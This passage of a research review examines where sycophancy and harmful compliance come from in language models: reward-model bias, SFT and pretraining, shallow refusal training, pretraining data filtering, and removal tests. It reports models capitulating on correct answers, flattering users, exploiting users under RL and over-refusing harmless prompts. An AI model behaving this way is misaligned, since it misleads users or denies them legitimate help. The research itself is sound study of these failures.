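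Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They had it score answers to users who held a misconception. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

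Optimising against this reward model had mixed results. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, adopting the user's suggested answer and repeating the user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeating mistakes became more common, as did giving warmer feedback on work the user liked. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, which did not happen.

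*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a mathematical reason why the direction can vary. In an idealised version of RLHF, the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* is

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where π₀ is the model before this training, *r* is the reward, β is the strength of the optimisation and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that every agreeing answer to some prompt earns the same reward, and that this is higher by *d* than the reward for every correcting answer. The training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β*d*). If that factor is 3, a model that agreed 10% of the time will agree 25% of the time, and one that agreed half the time will agree 75% of the time. A model that never agreed still never will. If *d* is negative, the same training reduces agreement.

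On this account, optimisation amplifies an existing tendency. In the model whose agreement rises from 10% to 25%, the increase depends on both the earlier tendency and the reward's bias toward agreement. Removing either in a test would show that it was necessary for the increase, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real origin.

The tilt toward agreement is common but far from universal. For questions where the user held a false belief, the same paper used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

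Raters can prefer agreement without making a mistake. In the Anthropic data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a 14.5-point preference for more agreeable answers when the user had made a valid factual claim. They point out that a dataset full of valid claims can favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded. A developer who searched such data for bad ratings would find few to delete.

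They also studied a source of pressure that involves no human raters. They trained one small Llama model with an automated judge told to emphasise values such as empathy or social harmony, and another with a judge told to play those values down. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher in the first model. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Some agreement depends on how people use the finished model. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by almost 7 points when a profile matching the user was placed directly before the question.

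Corrective data could reduce sycophantic agreement in all of these cases, so researchers have had to look for the cause of the agreement in other ways, mostly by testing models at successive points in training.

### When sycophancy appears

In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared Anthropic's models with and without RLHF, but the study is now hard to cite because later papers disagree about its result. Wei and colleagues write in one place that RLHF increased sycophancy, and in another that it did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. According to Yao and colleagues, large pretrained models already agreed with users, and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. These accounts could all describe a tendency that existed before RLHF and survived it. But someone who has read only that RLHF increased sycophancy will count the study as evidence for the ratings explanation, and someone who has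 read only Yao and colleagues' account will count it as evidence against.

Yao and colleagues also mention that the blogger nostalgebraist tried in 2023 to repeat one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models. Those models showed little or no sycophancy, so the tendency is not equally strong in all base models.

Yang and colleagues challenged the ratings explanation with three tests, which measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when rebutted, agreed with a user's opinion, or validated and flattered users who asked for personal advice. These are the scores at each checkpoint in percent, where higher means more sycophantic.

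| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
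| Validating the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

For these models, preference training clearly did not introduce most of the sycophancy that the tests measure. But Yang and colleagues' figure of at least 92% already present after SFT slightly overstates SFT's share. It comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, and a model uninfluenced by the user would still score about 50% on that test. Of the 42 points above that baseline, SFT accounts for 34.8, or 83%.

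The results in the table also don't fit a simple account of SFT. All three models were most likely to abandon correct answers before any SFT, but validation rose steeply with SFT. The largest single rise on opinions after SFT was in Olmo 3, from 81.8% to 93.5%. It came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Neither biased raters nor SFT examples obviously explain that rise.

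Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. On average, SFT data and preference data scored about the same, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. They call this evidence suggestive. The number of examples is a weak measure of influence, because preference training works on the contrast between two answers, and in all three models the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones. Many of the top datasets contained descriptions of named people and cheerful words such as "glad", so the direction may partly reflect tone. In Olmo 3, strengthening the direction barely increased sycophancy.

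### Two behaviours under one name

Yao and colleagues point out that counting changed answers mixes up the user's influence and the model's certainty. An answer changes only if the user's influence exceeds the model's initial preference for its own answer. They express that preference, or lead, as

lead = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer),

and call the amount by which a suggestion reduces it the push. With a lead of 1 and a push of 2, the model changes its answer. With a lead of 5 and the same push it doesn't, although the user has influenced it just as much. Training after the base model multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. A finished model can therefore seem less sycophantic than its base model merely because it is more certain, and the same certainty will protect its wrong answers.

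How much the base models deferred to a claim in the prompt already depended on who made it. They deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of this sort, the difference had the same direction in the base model and the finished model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases. Later training often made the differences larger but seldom reversed them. This kind of deference seems to come from pretraining.

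Yao and colleagues found a different pattern for capitulation, which they tested by letting a model answer correctly and then objecting, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In the three base models they could measure, the share of answers abandoned was mostly 20% or less, even among loosely held answers. The finished models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers. When the objection named another option, some gave up nearly all their answers, however firmly held. The training stage responsible varied, and OLMo 2, unlike Tülu 3, capitulated more with each successive stage.

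Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, cast doubt on whether capitulation always appears so late. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models on stories such as one in which someone puts peanuts in biscuits for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's verdict themselves so that it was the same for every checkpoint, then had the user push back. To isolate the effect of the pushback, they subtracted how often the model changed the verdict after a neutral remark. Both deference and capitulation were usually present before SFT or preference training, which then raised their average strength in some models and lowered it in others.

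These results may differ from those of Yao and colleagues because the models had to defend different kinds of answers. Yao and colleagues counted only factual answers that a model had chosen itself and got right. A base model might keep those but readily give up a moral verdict that someone else had written for it. Until someone runs both tests on the same checkpoints, it is safer to limit the claim that capitulation appears late to cases where a model gives up its own correct answer.

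### Why a date is not a cause

Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, but it is not a removal test. A new training stage usually changes the data, format and objective at once, and any of them might be responsible for the change in behaviour.

The most suggestive timing in Huang and Cai's study comes from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its extra probability of changing a verdict after the user stated the opposite opinion jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers began to include instructions in the pretraining data. The instructions may have caused the jump, but the mix also gained mathematics, code and worked reasoning at about that point. Results from other models don't show which addition was responsible. Apertus had instruction-like text in its pretraining data and stayed low until SFT, whereas K2-Horizon was already sycophantic at its first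 public checkpoint. To test the effect of the instructions, someone could return to the Olmo 3 checkpoint before the jump and train for 2,000 steps with the instructions replaced by other text, which would take fairly little compute.

A score that barely changes is no easier to interpret. Tülu 3's validation score was 74.5% after SFT and 73.7% after preference training. The preference data may have had no effect on validation, or some of its examples may have encouraged it while others discouraged it by as much. The preference data might also have produced validation if SFT had not already done so, in which case removing the SFT examples would achieve little.

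The spacing of the checkpoints can also change the apparent effect of a training stage. SFT more than doubled SmolLM3's rate of abandoning correct answers, from 24.5% at an intermediate checkpoint to 53.4%. Comparing the SFT model only with the base model, whose rate was 65.9%, would make SFT appear to have helped. When sycophancy appears to arise can also depend on the measure, since Blank and colleagues found a large rise at the preference stage in Olmo 3 and Yang and colleagues did not.

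Base models are also hard to test for behaviours that appear only in conversation, because they may be unable to hold one. Yao and colleagues had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of their test of objections because it stopped giving usable answers in the second turn. A disposition may form in one training stage and become visible only when a later stage gives the model the skill to express it.

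If deference and capitulation begin at different times, a single diagnosis of "sycophancy" may be wrong even if the evidence for it is good. The two remedies described above dealt with opinions and hints in the prompt, so they tested deference but not capitulation. Even a remedy that reduced both would not show that they had the same origin. Irpan and colleagues used the same consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and on one test cut their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. This does not show that models fall for disguised requests because of whatever taught them to agree with users.

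Different aspects of one behaviour can have different origins. Huang and Cai looked at how often a model gives way under pressure and which questions it gives way on. Pretraining was of little use in predicting which questions these would be in the finished model. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, they first accounted for the model's answers without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference training then removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. So a chatbot's general readiness to agree could come from pretraining, and its readiness to agree about the Great Wall from later training.

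## Refusal training and what it leaves in place

Researchers still disagree about where sycophancy comes from, but it is clearer why a chatbot can tell a stranger how to make something dangerous. It can do so only because it learned the relevant science, mostly from papers, textbooks and web pages in pretraining. When testers find such an answer, developers usually train the model on examples in which an assistant declines similar requests. The dangerous answers stop, although the model has presumably forgotten little of what it learned in pretraining.

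To give a harmful answer, a model needs both the relevant knowledge and a tendency to comply with the request, so removing either is enough to prevent the answer. A refusal patch of this kind can succeed by reducing the tendency to comply, even though the knowledge remains. Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining can also prevent the answer, by removing the knowledge from a model that would still comply.

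The claim that the model complied because it lacked examples of refusal is better than most explanations of this kind. Developers now routinely include such examples, so leaving them out would be abnormal in the sense that made Mary responsible for Sam's plant. But this explanation leaves out what the model knows. A model can learn to decline questions about virology whether it has read a great deal about the subject or nothing at all.

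### What a patch does to behaviour

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open base models to refuse harmful requests. Their SFT mix combined 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset with 16,000 ordinary ones to keep the models useful. In a second version, the safety examples also contained reasoning that led up to the decision to help or refuse. For a third, they used ORPO, a form of preference training similar to DPO. They tested the models on 420 harmful prompts, some direct and some disguised, and 250 harmless prompts designed to provoke needless refusals.

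| Model | Training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base model) | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None (base model) | 33.3% | 17.2% |
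| | SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% |

All three methods reduced harmful answers in every model, but usually also made the models refuse many harmless prompts. After SFT, Llama refused most of the harmless prompts and still answered a third of the harmful ones, which would make sense if it had learned to react more to how a request sounds than to its content. Gemma trained with reasoning was the exception and refused almost no harmless prompts. ORPO looks strongest against harmful prompts, but some of its advantage may come from the data, because it needed paired answers and so used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

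### The first few words

The best-known account of what refusal training changes is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). On a set of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had received no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues began its answers for it with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

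The base models could already continue a refusal convincingly, presumably because their pretraining data contained so many. The abilities to refuse and to answer both came from pretraining, and refusal training could make a model appear safe merely by making it start its response as a refusal.

To see whether real refusal training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

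*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)],

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the chat model gives to *y* as the next token, *q*(*y*) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. *D* is 0 where the models agree exactly. If there were only two possible first words, and training raised the probability of the refusing one from 10% to 99%, *D* would be about 2.2. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of the base model.

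Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training examples. People who write refusals have the assistant refuse at once, and it would be odd to write an answer that starts to help and then stops. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one. When they added examples that began badly and then turned into refusals, the change extended further into the answer and the refusals became more robust. The depth of the repair therefore depended on the corrective data, and a shallow repair does not show whether the original failure was shallow or deep.

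Later work mostly confirms the pattern but makes it look less like a fixed property of refusal training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, across three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Standard DPO still had some effect that far into an answer, though a weak one.

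*ShallowDefend* (2026) also accepts that current refusal training is shallow, but deliberately has the model decide early. The model first assesses the conversation, then produces an explicit decision that governs the rest of the response. Its difference from the unaligned model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Deciding early seems a reasonable design if the model has already assessed the request, but a poor one if the refusal depends entirely on a stock phrase.

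A model can still distinguish harmful from harmless content internally when refusal training has little effect on the later words of its answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity at different points in an answer, after inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. As the answer went on, this activity made harmful and harmless answers easier to tell apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment holds in selected models and settings but does not show that safety as a whole is merely a filter attached to an unchanged model.

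### What DPO did to toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a model to see what a similar repair had left behind. They worked with GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that continues text and often continues it with insults or obscenities. Part of each of its layers, called the MLP block, produces an output of the form

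output = Σ *m*ᵢ **v**ᵢ.

Each **v**ᵢ is a vector of weights that does not change with the text, and *m*ᵢ is a number, computed from the text, that sets how strongly the vector contributes. Lee and colleagues found vectors that made toxic words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the model's internal activity made its output less toxic, which is good evidence that these vectors helped cause the toxicity.

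They then used DPO to train the model on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed above 0.99. But *m*ᵢ fell, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the model's internal activity away from the region that activated those vectors. When Lee and colleagues made a few of the vectors easier to activate, the score went back up to 0.458, which is direct evidence that the training had suppressed a symptom.

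Lee and colleagues also remark that this result follows from the training objective. DPO penalises departures from the original model, so it favours solutions that change as little as possible. Removing the toxic vectors would have required an objective that penalised their presence.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the activity of the most toxic neurons (a neuron here is one vector with its multiplier) to its post-DPO level and left the other neurons unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the MLP blocks. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxic language and the others moved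 it closer, leaving a net reduction.

Some of the useful shifts increased the activity of neurons that oppose toxic language. Setting four groups of neurons to their post-DPO levels matched or exceeded DPO's effect in two models and came close in the other two. The 2024 explanation of how DPO worked was therefore too narrow. Its other finding, that training barely changes the vectors, held in all four models, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 again between the vectors before and after training.

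Toxic continuations differ from answers to dangerous questions, so a study of factual knowledge is a useful complement. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped where models store ordinary facts. They gave a model a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, and a false one placing Seattle there. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal activity at one layer and one word with the activity from the true statement. If this shifted the model towards answering "TRUE", that location mattered for the fact. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

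When Du and colleagues put activity from the base model into the finished model, it almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. Later training seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. But the direction in the model's activity that separates harmful from harmless requests changed. Although none of the facts tested was hazardous, there is no obvious reason why training on refusals would erase a fact about viruses and keep one about Paris.

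*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes restoring refusal in base models by copying in weights from their refusal-trained versions. Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious prompts as copying the weights of the other main component, attention. But adding more of the trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so their effects do not simply add up. Nguyen and colleagues found that activity in the first layer already affected refusal in nearly all their trained models. They take this as a sign that the models learned during pretraining what counts as harmful, and that the training examples mostly taught them how to respond to it.

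### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering, by contrast, removes training data. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted relearning for so long, had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. They treated any document containing at least two of the terms as suspect. The stricter filter removed every suspect document from all 550 billion tokens of training. A milder one passed suspect documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

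A model without such knowledge can still beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test of it, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that showed the model each option separately, and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Training them further on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but the same training soon defeated a safeguard applied after pretraining.

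This removal test is strong evidence that the suspect documents were necessary for the model to gain the knowledge, at this scale and with this data mix. It is weaker evidence of which documents mattered, because the stricter filter also removed a lot of harmless biology text.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, where they filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the chance baseline and preserved useful abilities.

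Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a sentence about catheters can appear in an otherwise harmless document. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth as much computation to predict medical text as badly as the largest token-filtered model. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but all of these models are tiny by current standards, and Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

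Filtering seems less durable when measured by the money needed to undo it than by the number of training steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly affected them on others, and the gap widened with model size. Most of the lost performance was on one family, the retroviruses. Further training on the missing sequences restored the performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long training runs O'Brien and colleagues used against their own models would cost about $50.

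That estimate assumes that someone already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect the real obstacle to be the data, since the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. For protein and genome models, the missing data may be a public collection of sequences, so filtering should protect these models less.

A model trained on filtered data can also perform poorly on a topic and still contain information about it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left out the viruses that infect animals and plants. A simple predictor using the model's internal activity could estimate the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering.

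Filtering hazardous material out of a language model's training data leaves the model's tendency to comply in place. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the missing facts. A safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous topics did better on this test, and combining it with filtering generally gave the best protection, although no combination withstood every test. O'Brien, the lead author, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a complete solution for models whose weights anyone can download, and doubts that filtering will keep working as models become more capable.

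### When suppression is what the developer wants

Refusal training takes little data and computation, and it preserves hazardous knowledge, much of which is also useful. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that harmful and benign science share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so any method that erases one is likely to damage the other. A developer may want the model to help a vaccine researcher but refuse someone who wants a weapon, and so may intend for it to keep its knowledge of virology.

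Suppression is also easier to reverse than filtering. Outsiders can exploit this, but it also lets a developer use the same model to serve the public with refusals and trusted specialists without them. Filtering normally requires two models for this, although Rathi and Radford found that a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a compromise called GRAM, which confines what the model learns about a hazardous subject to a removable module, so that one training run yields the equivalent of many filtered models. Anthropic says that it has not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models or used it in Claude, and that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

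There is some evidence that models need to have learned about harmful things to refuse them well. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models pretrained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but later training could reduce their toxicity more easily, up to a point. Their internal features for toxicity were also more distinct. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this applies to tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere, but not to precise facts that appear in a small set of documents.

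Rathi and Radford tested the idea directly by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. But the model trained without whole medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

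Rathi and Radford think the first model had an easy task, because it only had to detect that medical words were unfamiliar. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text, so they would probably struggle to refuse one subject and help with the other. Developers usually need that kind of distinction, since a blanket refusal to discuss biology would be simple to train but of little use. *Mark, Don't Erase* reports an experiment in which the model became more selective about what it refused when its training preserved more of the hazardous knowledge.

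Refusal training can affect what a model learns afterwards. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls earlier safety training a "safety buffer". In one training environment, two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit users harmfully, while chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. In other environments, safety training could have the opposite effect. Still, keeping a behaviour from being reinforced may help considerably even if the model retains the ability.

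Whether suppression is adequate depends heavily on who controls the model. In a blog post about their study, O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppression after pretraining is plausible only where people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors. The developer can then watch for refusals that fail and add other safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and anyone can train the model further.

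When a large company's model refuses a question, users often cannot tell whether it never learned the answer or learned it and then learned to decline. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, but in the same article Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complains that the large companies disclose very little about such work.

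## Removing suspect data and how the result can mislead

O'Brien and colleagues could filter out nearly all the text about biological threats because a list of technical terms was enough to recognise it. A habit such as agreeing with mistaken users has no such vocabulary, so a developer testing it by removal must first decide what to remove. If the developer chooses poorly, the real cause may seem to have had no effect. Even a good choice can mislead, because the model may learn the habit from several parts of the training data independently, or only from a combination of them.

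### What a removal test requires

The new run has to start from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any suspect data. From there, the settings, the remaining examples and their order should match the original run. Removing data also shortens training, which can change behaviour by itself. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept the total amount of training equal, and Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents they removed with unrelated ones.

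A further run should leave out an equal amount of data chosen at random. Luo and colleagues ranked the SFT examples of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by their estimated effect on refusals, then deleted those estimated to encourage refusal most. The model's average score on five safety tests fell from 0.805 to 0.792. Deleting random examples instead lowered the average further, to 0.772, so the smaller drop does not show that the suspect examples had taught the model to refuse.

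### Choosing what to remove

Data attribution offers several ways to choose which examples to remove. The simplest to define is leave-one-out, which means retraining the model without one example and measuring how much the behaviour changes. Doing this for every example in Olmo 3's preference data would take 260,000 runs. *GUDA* (2026), which deals with image generators, applies the same definition to whole groups, such as all the pictures in one artistic style. That needs far fewer runs, but someone has to choose the groups.

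Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without retraining. In the form that Luo and colleagues use, the influence of example *z* on a behaviour *f* is

influence = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *L*(*z*, θ) for its error on the example. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in parameter space in which a quantity grows fastest, and *H* describes how sharply the total training error curves as the parameters move. Giving *z* slightly more weight would move the parameters by an amount proportional to −*H*⁻¹∇*L*, and multiplying that by ∇*f* estimates how the behaviour would change. The formula assumes a tiny change in weight at the end of training. Deleting thousands of examples before training starts is a much larger change, so the estimate can be wrong about it.

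Probe-based methods compare directions in the model's internal activity. For preference data, a researcher measures how the activity changed during the training stage in which the failure appeared, and how it differs between the two answers in each preference pair. The main suspects are the pairs whose difference is closest in direction to the overall change. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probe-based methods approximate a form of influence function and can be more than ten times as fast.

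These methods sometimes work well. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) investigated a fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After preference training, the model complied with dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. Removing the preference pairs that the method ranked highest and retraining reduced this compliance by 63%. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, includes training examples with planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name made the retrained model repeat the errors less often, and attribution methods were better than simpler baselines at selecting these examples.

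The search becomes harder when many documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. One task used made-up functions that always return the same value. With one document per function, an attribution method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per function, it found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, the version of influence functions that Luo and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%.

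The problem is partly mathematical. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, the gradient for that token contains a factor of 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact add very little to the estimate. Averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further with irrelevant words. Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − *p* factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. A keyword search also did well because the invented functions had distinctive names, but a developer looking for the source of sycophancy would have no such names to search for.

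### When several datasets teach the same thing

The removal test can miss a cause when datasets teach the same thing, however good the search for suspect data. Suppose two datasets, the ratings and a set of fine-tuning conversations, both teach the earlier imaginary model to agree with users. The model fails whenever its score is above 0, and the rest of its training leaves it at −1. Either dataset alone adds 3 to the score, but both together also add only 3, because the second teaches nothing new.

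| Data in the mix | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dataset | −1 | No failure |
| Ratings only | 2 | Failure |
| Conversations only | 2 | Failure |
| Both | 2 | Failure |

If the developer starts with both datasets and removes only the ratings or only the conversations, the score stays at 2. These tests correctly show that neither dataset was necessary for the failure. But the developer would be wrong to conclude that neither dataset taught the model to agree, because the failure would disappear if the developer removed both.

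If the two effects added up, the original score would be 5 and removing either dataset would lower it to 2. The model would still fail, but a developer who measured how often it agreed, not just whether it passed a test, might notice the improvement. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are 1,023 ways to remove one or more of ten datasets.

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) gives the example of lightning striking a barn full of straw at the same moment that a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the same spot. The barn would still have burned if either one had been absent. Mackie observes that people hesitate to call either one the cause, and thinks the ordinary idea of a cause gives no clear answer in this case.

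He treats a different case as much clearer. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their organisation would have sent someone else. Smith and Jones still caused the crime, because the substitutes never acted. The training equivalent is a later stage that would have taught the model to agree if an earlier one had not already done so. Removing the earlier data does not change the finished model, as in the case of the barn. Checkpoints can help, because they show that the model was already agreeing before the later stage began.

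Redundancy may be common in fine-tuning data. In the July 2026 post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee, with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to remove various behaviours from an OLMo model by filtering out 10% of the documents. They chose which documents to remove using several kinds of attribution, including probes, influence functions and a language model as judge. For most behaviours, none of these worked better than removing documents at random, though refusal was an exception. The model said "Your feelings are valid" as often as before, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

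The attribution methods could find harmful data in an easier case, where Rosser and Lee had mixed data that causes emergent misalignment with benign data. Rosser and Lee also found that training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems, could reproduce most of an assistant's general habits. If many parts of the data can each teach a habit, removing one part should have little effect. The post's measurements are open to some doubt, because a commenter could not reproduce one of its starting comparisons, a gap between 29% and 96%. The commenter measured 69% for the base model, possibly because the questions were different.

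### A fault spread across a whole dataset

The preference data for Olmo 3 is an example of a cause that filtering missed. Training on it raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. Blank and colleagues measured this rate by asking 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in their study answered correctly, then following each answer with objections such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again."

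In 125,000 of the pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen answers and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected ones. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations.

Blank and colleagues had a language model check every pair for agreement with the user. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the belief was true. The data therefore appeared to discourage sycophancy, and someone reading it would have found little to suspect.

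Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's method, which had worked on OLMo 2, to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but this did not reduce the sycophancy. They also tried selecting pairs by how well they matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. Under Olmo 3's normal training settings, training on the 25,000 best-matching pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs.

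Training on random samples of different sizes helps explain why the filter failed. The samples came from the pairs written by the large and small Qwen models.

| Preference data | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 pairs | 14.3% |
| 20,000 pairs | 17.9% |
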